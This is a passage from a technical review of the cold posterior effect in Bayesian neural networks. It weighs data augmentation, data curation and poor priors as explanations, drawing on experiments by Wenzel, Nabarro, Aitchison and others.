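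They called the experiment "slightly inconclusive" but maintained that the cold posterior effect remains when the likelihood is clean. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* uses the same curves as evidence that T = 1 is near-optimal.

Both readings are defensible. The accuracy gain of 0.7 points is more than three standard errors, so it is probably not just noise, although choosing the best of several temperatures on the test set inflates it. But with augmentation and batch normalisation, cooling had raised the same network's accuracy by more than four points and had also improved the cross-entropy, which did not improve here. If some cold posterior effect remained without augmentation, it was at most about a sixth of the original in accuracy.

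The two teams also reported different accuracies for what should be the same network. At T = 1, with FRN and no augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues got 87.1%, while the later team, using the released code, got 84.27%. Some setting must have differed, but it is unclear which. This matters less for the main question, because without augmentation neither team found anything like the large gain that cooling brings with it.

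Wenzel and colleagues' text model was a better argument, because it showed the effect without augmentation. That result is also less certain now. The later team ran the released code with its default settings and reached 85.5% at T = 1, compared with the 81% they cite from the original paper.

### Building augmentation into the model

Turning augmentation off can show whether it triggers the effect, but not why. One proposed reason is that the usual sampler's target is not a valid likelihood. Nabarro and colleagues tested this in 2021 by keeping the augmentation and writing a valid likelihood for it.

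Their approach is to average the network's output over the altered copies of an image, and to let that average predict the image's single label. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. One can therefore average at either stage. With f(x′) for the logits on a copy x′, the two likelihoods are

averaged probabilities: p(y | x, θ) = mean over x′ of softmax_y f(x′)

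averaged logits: p(y | x, θ) = softmax_y (mean over x′ of f(x′))

Both sum to 1 over the classes. With either one, there is no need to decide how many observations the copies count as, because a mean does not grow with the number of copies.

Nabarro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two copies of one image in a two-class problem. The network's logits are (10, −10) on one copy, which makes it practically certain of class 1, and (−1, 1) on the other, which gives class 1 a probability of 12%.

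| Treatment | Class 1 | Class 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sampler (geometric mean) | 0.35 | 0.00004 | 0.35 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Averaged logits | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Averaging the logits gives a nearly certain prediction, because the confident copy outweighs the less confident one, while averaging the probabilities gives a prediction close to even odds. Averaging probabilities therefore pushes the network more strongly towards invariance, since the network can be confident about an image only if it is confident about nearly all the copies.

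For any logits, rescaling the geometric means in the top row to sum to 1 gives exactly the bottom row. The usual sampler's target is therefore the averaged-logit likelihood multiplied by the penalty on disagreement between copies, so switching to the averaged-logit likelihood removes only that penalty.

### Bounds and the exact case

Averaging over every possible copy of an image at every step takes too much computation. Nabarro and colleagues used random flips and 32-by-32 crops from images padded by four pixels on each side, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 distinct copies. At each step they instead drew K random copies of an image, averaged over those, and took the logarithm.

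By Jensen's inequality, the result is again a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and the bound tightens as K grows. At K = 1 both likelihoods reduce to the usual treatment. In the earlier example, where the correct label has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and the exact average is 0.700, the bound corresponds to a probability of 0.671 at K = 1, 0.685 at K = 2 and 0.696 at K = 8.

Nabarro and colleagues used K = 8 and checked this choice on 512 test images. The estimated log-likelihood improved clearly from K = 1 to K = 2 and levelled off by about K = 8. They used a network sampled at T = 0.001 for this check, so the bound could be somewhat looser at T = 1.

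To avoid bounds altogether, they also defined a "finite orbit" of eight alterations, drawn at random before training. They used only those eight in both training and testing. The average over eight copies is easy to compute in full, so the likelihood is exact as well as valid. However, the network sees only eight versions of each image instead of up to 162.

They first tried the averaging with ordinary SGD, using randomly augmented copies of each image and the same amount of computation for every method. Averaging probabilities worked somewhat better than averaging logits. Using several copies per training step clearly helped on CIFAR-100, helped slightly on CIFAR-10, and gave mixed results on pictures of clothing. So averaging probabilities is a reasonable way to train a network even without a Bayesian motive.

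### The temperature sweeps

For the Bayesian experiments, Nabarro and colleagues used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the sampler code of Fortuin and colleagues. Each run had 60 cycles of 50 epochs. They saved the network after each of the last five epochs in a cycle, giving 300 networks to average. The experiments took about 60 days of GPU time.

| Treatment of augmentation | Status of the likelihood | Cold posterior effect |
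|---|---|---|
| None | exact | minimal |
| Usual sampler, one random copy | invalid | present |
| Averaged probabilities, 8 random copies | close lower bound | present; best result overall, at T = 0.001 |
| Averaged probabilities, 8 fixed copies | exact | present |
| Averaged logits, 8 random copies | close lower bound | present; better than averaged probabilities at T = 1 |
| Averaged logits, 8 fixed copies | exact | absent; worst result overall |

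The most informative result is that cooling still helped when probabilities were averaged over eight fixed copies, because that likelihood is valid and exact. An invalid likelihood therefore cannot be the only reason that augmentation produces the effect. The averaged-logit model with random copies supports the same conclusion, since it differs from the usual treatment mainly in having no penalty on disagreement.

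The best temperature, T = 0.001, is also hard to explain by counting augmented copies as extra data. Even if all 162 copies of an image were independent observations, that would justify cooling only to about T = 0.006.

One valid model, which averaged logits over eight fixed copies, did not show the effect. Nabarro and colleagues discount it because it performed worst of all their models by a wide margin. They argue that the theorem favouring T = 1 applies only to a correct model, and that a model that predicts this badly is probably not correct. They concede that this argument would fail if the model had performed as well as the others. The argument is reasonable, but it uses predictive performance to judge whether a model is correct, and the best performance came at T = 0.001, where the predictions no longer follow from the model by Bayes' rule.

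Inaccurate sampling could also explain the remaining effect. Nabarro and colleagues checked their sampler with the kinetic temperature, which estimates the actual temperature of a run from the sampler's momentum. The estimate matched the intended temperature in every setting. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* monitored similar diagnostics and still could not exclude inaccurate inference.

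HMC would give a stronger check, but the HMC experiments on CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* left out augmentation, partly because random alterations make the target noisy, which HMC cannot handle. A model with eight fixed copies has no such randomness, so HMC could sample from it, but would need roughly eight times the already very large amount of compute.

### A valid likelihood is not necessarily the right one

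Nabarro and colleagues argue that augmentation improves networks so much that a model with it is very likely closer to the truth than a model without it. Contrary to the usual interpretation, they conclude that the effect's absence without augmentation is the artifact, and that its presence in the augmented model needs explaining. They suggest that either data curation or the prior causes the effect.

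The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a model without augmentation leaves out true information about the images. But this information can be included in more than one valid way, and Nabarro and colleagues' appendix shows how much the choice can matter.

They consider regression with a Gaussian process, where exact inference is possible. The data are a single observation, y = 2.5 at x = −4, and the augmentation flips the sign of x. Averaging the function's outputs over x and −x makes the function symmetric by construction, so the prediction at x = 4 is also close to 2.5.

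Averaging the likelihoods instead, which is the regression counterpart of averaging probabilities, amounts to assuming that the observation came from either −4 or 4, but it is unknown which. The posterior is an even mixture of the two cases. At x = 4, half of the probability lies near 2.5 and the other half stays around the prior mean of zero. With ten identical observations, only 1 in 512 of the mixture's components assigns them all to the same input, and the two models nearly agree.

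An image dataset usually contains each photograph once, which is closer to the case of one observation, where the models differ most. Averaging probabilities treats the label as information about one unknown copy of the image, whereas people who augment data hold the stronger belief that the label applies to every copy. This likelihood, though valid, could therefore understate the evidence in the labels, and a sharpened posterior would partly make up for that. Averaging logits matches the stronger belief, but with random copies that model showed the effect too. The experiments thus rule out an invalid likelihood as the sole cause, but augmentation could still cause the effect in some other way.

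### Why augmentation could trigger the effect anyway

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a doctoral thesis, offers an account of the effect that does not depend on whether the likelihood is valid. When only the likelihood is tempered, raising its exponent moves posterior weight towards networks with a lower training loss. The average test loss of the sampled networks then falls at a rate equal to the covariance, across those networks, between their total training loss and their test loss. Further cooling therefore helps if the networks that fit the training data better also tend to predict better, and hurts if they overfit.

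The thesis shows that augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect when the altered copies carry additional information about the process that generates the data. The training loss on augmented images then predicts the test loss better. The thesis first derives this for the average loss of individual networks, then gives similar conditions for the loss of their averaged prediction, which is the loss that matters for a Bayesian neural network.

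The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Cooling raised the test cross-entropy without augmentation, as one would expect from overfitting, and lowered it with augmentation. The account explains when cooling should help, but not why the posterior at T = 1 is too spread out. It is compatible with a poor prior, too much assumed label noise or undercounted copies as the cause.

### Newer experiments without augmentation

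Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that the effect can occur without augmentation. They left augmentation out so that it would not obscure the influence of the prior and the inference method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and smaller convolutional networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using seven inference methods, four families of priors and three random seeds for each setting.

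They found a pronounced effect with their two mean-field variational methods and mixed results with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a single trained network. All three methods replace the posterior with a simple Gaussian, and the two variational ones performed worst overall even at their best temperatures. SG-MCMC approximates the posterior very differently, so these results do not contradict the SG-MCMC experiments, in which the effect nearly vanished without augmentation. The study had no runs with augmentation, so it cannot show how much augmentation would have increased the effect.

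## Can data curation account for the effect?

People who build image benchmarks discard pictures whose content is unclear. Aitchison argues that this makes the ordinary likelihood wrong, with or without augmentation. Because a picture is kept only if people agree on what it shows, its label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion. The ordinary likelihood treats the label as one person's opinion and so gives it too little weight. A temperature below 1 restores some of that weight.

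### Several labellers, one label

In Aitchison's deliberately simple model of curation, S labellers see the same image, drawn at random from a large pool. Each must choose a class independently, and chooses at random if the image is unclear. The image enters the dataset only if all S choose the same class, which becomes its label.

Let p_y be the probability that a single labeller chooses class y, which is the quantity that the network's output for class y represents. Because the labellers choose independently,

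P(kept with label y | x, θ) = p_y(x, θ)^S

This is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, which is likelihood tempering at T = 1/S. Multiplying the factors is legitimate here because S people each made a separate judgement, whereas augmented copies of an image share one.

Suppose three labellers sort images into two classes. Each chooses the correct class with probability 0.9 for a clear image and 0.6 for an ambiguous one.

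| | Clear image (p = 0.9) | Ambiguous image (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the correct class | 0.729 | 0.216 |
| All three agree, on either class (image kept) | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| The label is correct, given that the image was kept | 0.999 | 0.771 |

The clear image is about 2.6 times as likely to survive curation, and the surviving labels are more reliable than those of any single labeller. Multiplying a network's logits by S would give the probabilities in the bottom row.

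Aitchison rejects the bottom row as the likelihood, even though every image in the dataset is one that the builders kept, because whether an image survives depends on the same probabilities that the network is trying to learn. Agreement is likely only where one class is much more likely than the others, so an image's survival is evidence that no boundary between classes runs close to it, whatever its label. The full likelihood p^S, the product of the bottom two rows, includes the evidence from both the image's survival and its label.

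### The discarded images

An exact treatment must also account for the images that the dataset's builders discarded because the labellers disagreed. Each discarded image contributes a factor of 1 − Σ_y p_y^S to the likelihood, which is the probability that S labellers do not all choose the same class y.

Suppose the builders kept one clear image and discarded one ambiguous image. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on both images. Network B gives it 0.9 on the clear image and 0.6 on the ambiguous one. The kept image has a likelihood of 0.729 under both networks, so it favours neither. The probability of disagreement on the discarded image is 0.27 under A and 0.72 under B, so that image favours B by a factor of 2.7.

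Without the discarded images, nothing in the data counts against a network that is confident everywhere. One could in principle average over all the images the builders might have discarded, but that requires the distribution of the original pool, which nobody knows. The usual cold posterior is the Bayes posterior of the consensus model without the likelihood factors for the discarded images, so Aitchison does not expect the best temperature to equal 1/S exactly.

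### Why the test set matters

Aitchison tested the model on simulated data from a known Gaussian process, the same setting in which T = 1 had been best for ordinary labels. The simulated labellers drew their labels from the true class probabilities, and only unanimous points counted as kept. Three versions of the experiment gave different answers:

| Training | Testing | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
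| Kept and discarded points, exact likelihood | Kept and discarded points, exact likelihood | 1 |
| Kept points only, one-labeller likelihood, S = 4 | Kept and discarded points, exact likelihood | about 1 |
| Kept points only, one-labeller likelihood | Kept points only, one-labeller likelihood | falls as S rises, roughly as 1/S |

The effect appears in the bottom row, which corresponds to the standard benchmark setup. The middle row is more surprising because cooling does not help when the test covers all the points, even though the training data are curated and the likelihood ignores this.

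A small neural network with 30 hidden units, trained on 100 simulated examples, behaved like the Gaussian process in the bottom row. Aitchison averaged the results over 500 datasets. The best temperature was 1 for a single labeller and fell as the number of labellers, S, rose. With many labellers, the curves were so flat that the best temperature was hard to identify, but it may have been even lower than 1/S. Aitchison cautions that these results are sensitive to the accuracy of the sampler.

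We can see why the test set matters so much by comparing the scores of two hypothetical networks. One has learned the one-labeller probabilities of the three-labeller example exactly. The other is sharper and gives the probabilities in the bottom row of the first table.

| Image | Test set | Cross-entropy, one-labeller probabilities | Cross-entropy, sharper probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | unfiltered, one labeller | 0.325 | 0.661 |
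| Clear | filtered, three labellers | 0.108 | 0.010 |
| Ambiguous | unfiltered, one labeller | 0.673 | 0.746 |
| Ambiguous | filtered, three labellers | 0.604 | 0.538 |

A prior that correctly describes a single labeller's uncertainty assumes too much uncertainty for filtered labels, and cooling lets the training data outweigh it. If this explains the effect, a cold posterior's sharper predictions score better on the filtered benchmark test set but worse on unfiltered images.

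*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* found the same dependence on the test set in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The team split the training set in two and trained a small ResNet on one part to label images. For each image in the other part, they drew S labels from the network's predicted probabilities and kept the image only if all S labels agreed. The network was overconfident on many images, so they flattened its probabilities before drawing the labels to produce more disagreement.

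The SG-MCMC sampler was run on the kept images for various values of S, the number of labellers. Cooling did not help on the full test set with labels drawn from the labelling network, but it did help when the test set was filtered with the same number of labellers as the training set. Curation also shrinks the training set, which can produce a cold posterior effect by itself on SVHN, but that cannot explain the difference between the two tests, because both used the same training images.

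The flattening let the team choose how ambiguous the images would be, so this experiment tests what curation can do rather than what it did in SVHN. It is also unclear whether the runs used augmentation. The paper lists it as switched on, but augmentation produced a clear effect on SVHN in another of the paper's experiments and no effect here with the unfiltered test set. The extra label noise may have cancelled the effect of augmentation, or the listing may be wrong.

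### How people labelled CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Standard benchmarks meet the condition the simulations point to. Their builders usually create the data in one process and then split it into training and test sets, although that process differs from the model.

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which builds a new test set in a similar way, recounts that the pictures in Tiny Images came from searching for about 75,000 nouns on search engines, which often returned wrong results. The researchers who built CIFAR-10 assigned each student a class and had them go through the pictures found under that name, rejecting those that did not belong. They paid by the hour, so the students had no reason to rush. The researchers then checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates.

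Students were instructed that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one, and that they should reject any picture with several equally prominent objects. But they were not to reject a picture merely because of an unusual viewpoint, a partly hidden object or a cluttered background.

Each student answered yes or no about a class that the search term had already proposed, and the researchers could see that answer when they checked it, so nobody chose one of ten labels independently. If one student and one researcher looked at each picture, S would be two, or three if the search term counts as an opinion. But the number of people may be a poor guide to how strict the filter was. Students had to judge whether they would be quite likely to name the class themselves, and a careful student might reject nearly every picture that only 60% of people would recognise, whereas three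 independent labellers would let 28% of such pictures through in the two-class example.

SVHN fits the model less closely. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, describe how a program searched street photographs for house numbers, using a low threshold to avoid favouring easy ones. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then screened the detected patches and transcribed the digits. About 99% of the patches were false detections. Most of the rejected patches were therefore detector errors, which workers could reject without disagreeing about a digit.

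The workers also transcribed digits from the whole house number, while in the benchmark's usual format a network receives one digit cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. Netzer and colleagues estimated that people read the cropped digits with about 98% accuracy, so some ambiguity remains in the images even if the labels are nearly always right.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* reports that the papers on both datasets omit how many people labelled each image and whether they all had to agree. ImageNet is closer to Aitchison's model because its builders included an image only if several Mechanical Turk workers agreed on its class. Neither paper used ImageNet in its curation experiments.

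Papers differ on how clean the CIFAR-10 labels are. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which collected new labels for the images, treats the error rate of the original ones as zero. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, differ. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because it contains images close to the boundary between classes, unlike datasets whose builders selected only good examples of each class.

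The two claims are compatible, since a picture can have the right label and still confuse many people. In this dataset, CIFAR-10H, Aitchison found that all 50 or so people agreed on almost half of the images, and at most two dissented on more than three quarters. Aitchison takes this as a sign that the effective S is large, perhaps above 10, but notes that one cannot estimate it without knowing the pool of images.

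However, high agreement is weak evidence of strong filtering, because it could also mean that most pictures of ships and horses are easy to recognise. The confusing pictures that remain are more informative, because a filter that required ten labellers to agree would let very few of them through. A picture on which people split evenly between two classes would pass only once in 512 times.

### Experiments with many labels per image

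The most direct test is to compare a curated dataset with an uncurated one. Aitchison did this with Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy by answering a questionnaire. The images were selected for properties such as brightness, but not for clarity. Aitchison merged the answers into nine classes and built two datasets of 12,500 images, each split into 2,500 for training and 10,000 for testing. One was a random sample, and the other contained the images on which volunteers agreed most, chosen to preserve the balance of classes.

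A ResNet-18 sampled with SG-MCMC showed a much stronger cold posterior effect on the curated images than on the random sample. Lowering the temperature changed test error and test log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated images and by about 20% on the random sample. Aitchison attributes the effect on the random sample to causes other than curation, such as a mismatched model or a biased sampler.

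The galaxy experiment is the best evidence that curation matters on real images, because its two datasets have the same size and classes and the networks were trained the same way. But the curation was severe, keeping roughly the clearest 5% of the collection. The experiment also augmented the images by rotating them at random angles. It shows that cooling helps more when the labels are clean, but not that clean labels are enough to produce the effect.

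Aitchison's model also implies that cooling should become unnecessary if the network is trained on all the labels that the labellers gave. The original votes for CIFAR-10 do not exist, so Aitchison used CIFAR-10H as a substitute, training on its 10,000 relabelled test images and testing on the usual 50,000 training images. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image. It still helped with all 50, but far less.

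The result follows almost automatically from the design, because fifty labels that mostly agree make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is close to tempering it at T = 0.02. Aitchison acknowledges this and replies that Bayesian inference has to use all the data, including every label. That is a good reason to use all 50 labels when they are available, but it does not show that the original labels came from unanimous agreement, because the later volunteers had no influence on which images entered CIFAR-10.

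*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) repeated the experiment in two variations. The first replaced the human labels with an artificial mixture that put most of the probability on the recorded class and spread 0.1 over the classes. Weighting this likelihood by 50 also helped remove the effect, although the artificial labels contained no new human judgements. The second sampled fewer labels per image from the human votes. The effect appeared only with five labels or fewer, and with ten or more the best temperature was 1 or higher.

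They conclude that the best temperature does not correspond exactly to the number of labellers and that the extra weight is what matters. The second result damages Aitchison's explanation less than it appears to. If the original filter was as strict as requiring about ten labellers to agree, ten labels per image would be enough for a temperature of 1 to work best, and more would call for a temperature above 1. But the experiment measures only how much extra weight the likelihood needs, not why it needs it. They also found that the code Aitchison had adapted uses data augmentation, which Aitchison's paper does not mention in describing this experiment. Undercounted augmented copies could therefore explain the same five-to-tenfold shortfall.

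In another experiment, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect disappeared and then reversed, so that temperatures close to 1 did better. Aitchison concludes that cooling exploits the reliability of the labels, and that a poor prior is an unlikely cause because, if it were the cause, label noise should make little difference.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow. Cooling makes a network fit its training labels more closely, which becomes harmful when many of them are wrong. Label noise would therefore weaken the effect under nearly every explanation of it, including a bad prior.

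Aitchison also tested whether the effect depends on averaging over networks. Cooling the whole posterior does not move its mode, but tempering only the likelihood does, because it weakens the prior's relative influence. Aitchison trained single ResNet-18 networks with SGD to find the mode, without batch normalisation, which would have made the penalty on large weights ineffective. Tempering helped greatly. The curation explanation predicts this, but so does any account in which the prior has too much influence. Practitioners had long found that the best weight decay is weaker than a sensible Gaussian prior implies.

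### Curation and unlabelled images

The consensus model also has a use that does not involve temperature, in semi-supervised learning, where a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Common methods push the network towards confident predictions on the unlabelled images. An ordinary likelihood does not justify this, because under it an image without a label carries no information about the weights. Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, point out that the unlabelled images in benchmark experiments usually come from a curated dataset whose labels the experimenter has hidden. The network can then learn from the fact that labellers agreed on each image.

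The log-probability of agreement is log Σ p_y^S. Two popular training objectives are lower bounds on it. Entropy minimisation, which penalises spread-out predictions, gives the bound (S − 1) Σ p_y log p_y. Pseudo-labelling, which treats the network's current best guess as the true label, gives the bound S log p_max, where p_max is the probability of that guess.

| Prediction, S = 3 | Log-probability of agreement | Entropy bound | Pseudo-label bound |
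|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.315 | −0.650 | −0.316 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −1.273 | −1.346 | −1.532 |

Pseudo-labelling is nearly exact when the network is confident, and entropy minimisation is closer when it is not. Ganev and Aitchison also extend the argument to methods that augment the unlabelled images. They average the predicted probabilities over altered copies of each image, then raise the averages to the power S. This is the averaged-probability likelihood that Nabarro and colleagues later tested with cold posteriors, with curation added.

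They first tried a small Bayesian network on simulated data, with 100 labelled points and up to 1,600 unlabelled ones, some of which the simulated labellers had disagreed about. As expected, the unlabelled points did not help when S was 1, but they improved both accuracy and log-likelihood for every larger S they tried.

They then returned to Galaxy Zoo 2 and trained a ResNet-18 with SGD on 2,000 labelled images and up to 6,000 unlabelled ones. In the curated version, which kept the 8.2% of images with the most agreement, unlabelled images substantially reduced the error rate and slightly improved the log-likelihood. In the uncurated version, a few unlabelled images helped very slightly, but many made performance far worse.

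This supports the claim that curation leaves a pattern in the images that a network can exploit. It is less informative about cold posteriors, because the real-image experiment used neither a temperature nor sampling. Most theories would also predict that a network guesses the labels of clear images more accurately than those of unclear ones, and so gains more from training on its guesses for the clear images. Ganev and Aitchison add that classes can be well separated without curation, and that their method cannot distinguish this natural separation from separation caused by curation.

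### Is real curation strong enough?

CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, yet with SG-MCMC and no data augmentation, the best temperature on each is close to 1. An uncurated test set cannot explain this, because the test images came from the same process as the training images. The curation of these two datasets was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* addresses the objection that the model exaggerates real curation. It argues that unanimity is the most extreme filter, so if it produced no effect, a milder filter would not either. But its own experiment found an effect when the test set was filtered as well. The argument therefore shows only that a milder filter should have a smaller effect. This fits the results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it also means that curation explains little of the effect that Wenzel and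 colleagues reported.

The best temperature is also too low for curation to explain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with averaged probabilities, it was 0.001, which would correspond to about 1,000 unanimous labellers under the consensus model. The relation between temperature and number of labellers is only approximate, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 1,000 labellers and the one student and one checker behind each CIFAR-10 label.

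If curation caused the effect, the best temperature also should not depend on the number of training images, but the effect is stronger on smaller random subsets of SVHN. The effect should also appear under any accurate inference method, because its cause would lie in the labels. But in experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026, the strength of the effect depended on the inference method, even though the datasets were the same.

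Clean labels seem more likely to be a condition for the effect than its source. With augmentation, adding label noise removes the effect, and selecting clear galaxies strengthens it. Without augmentation, clean labels do little on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This would make sense if cooling helps by fitting the training labels more closely, since a closer fit helps only when the labels are right. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* compared augmentation alone with curation alone on subsets of SVHN, but it used a trained network in place of human labellers. None of these studies checked the explanation by making that comparison on images filtered by people. Repeating the Galaxy Zoo comparison without rotations would be a simple start.

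In the 2020 paper, Aitchison lists mismatched models and sampler errors as causes alongside curation, and still expects some tempering on uncurated data, though less. Aitchison warns that a need for very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the inference or the prior. Bachmann and colleagues also list curation among several proposed causes, but describe augmentation's role as particularly pronounced.

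## What points to the prior as the cause?

Data augmentation cannot explain the cold posterior effect in Wenzel and colleagues' text classifier, which was trained without it, and data curation explains little of the effect in image classifiers. Wenzel and colleagues suspected their prior, N(0, I), which gives every weight a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their "bad prior hypothesis" is that such priors carry strong unintended assumptions, which do more damage as networks get deeper and larger.

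### Why the data may not overrule the prior

The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + log p(θ)

The log-likelihood has one term for each of the n training examples, while the prior enters once, so the prior's relative influence shrinks roughly as 1/n. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the prior supplies 10% of the posterior precision with nine observations, about 1% with 90 and about 0.1% with 900. In a model with few parameters, the prior soon has little effect.

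A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, more than five for each CIFAR-10 training image. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* argues that the data do not outweigh the prior in models with so many parameters. In linear regression with 20 weights and 10 observations, for example, the weights can move in at least 10 independent directions without changing any prediction on the training inputs. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the posterior there is just the prior. Moving the weights in those directions does change predictions on new inputs, so these predictions depend on the prior no matter how well the model fits the data.

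Predictions depend on the weights only through the function the network computes. A prior over weights, combined with an architecture, induces a prior over functions, because each random draw of the weights gives one particular rule for turning images into class probabilities. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* even states that a weight prior has no meaning in isolation. A harmless-looking Gaussian over weights could put nearly all its probability on functions that no one would expect. Wenzel and colleagues cite a precedent from a simpler statistical setting, where a prior over the probabilities of a set of categories had a strong side effect that its proposers did not recognise.

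### What networks from the prior look like

Wenzel and colleagues checked the prior by sampling from it. They drew ResNet-20 weights from N(0, I), ran all the CIFAR-10 training images through each network and averaged the predicted class probabilities over the images. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so a sensible average would be roughly uniform. Instead, each network gave most of the probability to the same few classes for every image. The favoured classes differed between networks, so the average over 100 networks was close to uniform. In effect, the prior makes it likely that nearly all the images belong to the same few classes, without favouring any particular classes.

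The size of the logits is part of the reason. If ten logits are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, the largest exceeds the next by about 0.5 on average, a gap that makes the top class about 1.7 times as probable as the second. With standard deviation 10, the gap is about 5.4 and the top class is over 200 times as probable. Large weights easily produce large logits. In a fully connected network with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, a layer with 128 inputs and weights of variance 1 multiplies the typical size of the signal by √(128/2) = 8, so three such layers multiply it by 512.

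He scaling, a standard rule for initialising networks, prevents this growth by setting the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of inputs. Wenzel and colleagues tried it as a prior, but the networks still concentrated on a few classes. They suspected the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs, but cutting the prior standard deviation of these terms to one millionth did not help. In the full temperature experiment, networks with He-scaled weights performed worse overall and the cold posterior effect remained.

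They had similar trouble generating the synthetic data for which T = 1 was best. With a standard deviation of 1 for the small network's weights, nearly all the labels fell into one class, and with 0.05 the labels hardly depended on the input. They settled on He-scaled weights with small biases. So even for a network with ten units per layer, finding a Gaussian prior whose typical functions resembled a classification problem took some care.

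*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* disputes that any of this shows a serious fault. It reproduces the one-class behaviour with a prior variance of 10 and attributes it to the scale of the logits and the softmax. Over a fairly wide range of smaller scales, the random networks spread their predictions over the classes. The paper suggests choosing the scale by cross-validation or using a standard deviation of 0.24, the value implied by a standard weight decay. Even with the prior variance of 10, posterior samples quickly corrected the scale as the number of training examples rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

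The paper adds that other properties of the prior matter more, because more data does not remove their effect. One is which images tend to get similar outputs under the prior. In a small convolutional network with random weights, outputs for two images of handwritten digits correlated more strongly when both showed the same digit, at every prior scale tested.

This reply is largely persuasive about the one-class test, since a wrong assumption that a thousand labels can correct should do little harm with 50,000. But it does not explain why the predictions stayed concentrated under He scaling, which gives standard deviations of about 0.06 to 0.12 in most convolutional layers of a ResNet-20, well below 0.24. The two papers used different variants of the network, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, sampling from the prior does not show whether cooling helps, so making the case against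 the prior requires experiments that vary the temperature.

### Changing the variance, depth and width

Wenzel and colleagues trained their ResNet-20 with prior variances from 0.001 to 10 and tested a range of temperatures for each. The best temperature was always well below 1, and performance was poor at every temperature when the variance was 0.001. They concluded that there is no "simple" fix of the prior.

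The sweep over prior variances also addresses the objection that cooling the whole posterior tightens the prior. If cooling helped only by tightening the prior, it would not help at the best variance. It helped at every variance tested, so counting the data more heavily must have contributed.

However, the sweep has two weaknesses as evidence about the prior. First, the networks were trained with augmentation, which causes most of the effect in this setting, so the sweep may show only that rescaling a Gaussian prior cannot undo what augmentation does. Second, the networks used batch normalisation. Doubling all the weights in a convolutional layer leaves its normalised output unchanged, so changing the prior variance of those weights hardly affects the prior over functions. A wider or narrower Gaussian acts mainly through the last layer and the normalisation parameters.

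A reader commenting on the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* objected that Wenzel and colleagues tested only priors with fixed scales, whereas work on Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s had used adjustable ones. The reader added that a single scale for all layers does not work well even with one hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that the shape of a fixed prior made little difference, but they warn that this does not make priors unimportant.

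In their capacity experiment, Wenzel and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of layers at a width of 128 units, then varied the width with three layers. The best temperature fell as the networks got deeper or wider. The bad prior hypothesis predicts this, since functions drawn from the N(0, I) prior become more extreme with each added layer or unit. But larger networks may also be harder to sample accurately, and the team's standard recipe for CIFAR-10 includes augmentation, which may affect networks of different sizes differently.

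### Shrinking the training set

If the prior is bad, it should do the most harm when there are few training examples. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the training set and comparing the Bayes average at T = 1 with a single network trained by SGD on the same objective, including the prior.

On IMDB film reviews, the Bayes average got worse quickly as the training set shrank, and more than the SGD network did. On CIFAR-10, the Bayes average got worse gradually, while the SGD network's cross-entropy rose sharply. Wenzel and colleagues called the results inconclusive but thought that they somewhat implicated the prior. The CIFAR-10 result hardly supports this. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiment never lowers the temperature. It only compares the average with one optimised network, which may overfit small datasets for reasons unrelated to the prior.

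*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) describes a more direct test. The team trained a ResNet-20 with the N(0, I) prior, without augmentation, on random SVHN subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images and swept the temperature for each size. On the full training set, T = 1 had been close to optimal.

A bad prior should produce a stronger effect on smaller subsets, whereas the consensus-labelling theory predicts the same best temperature at every size, because a random subset of curated images is as strictly curated as the full set.

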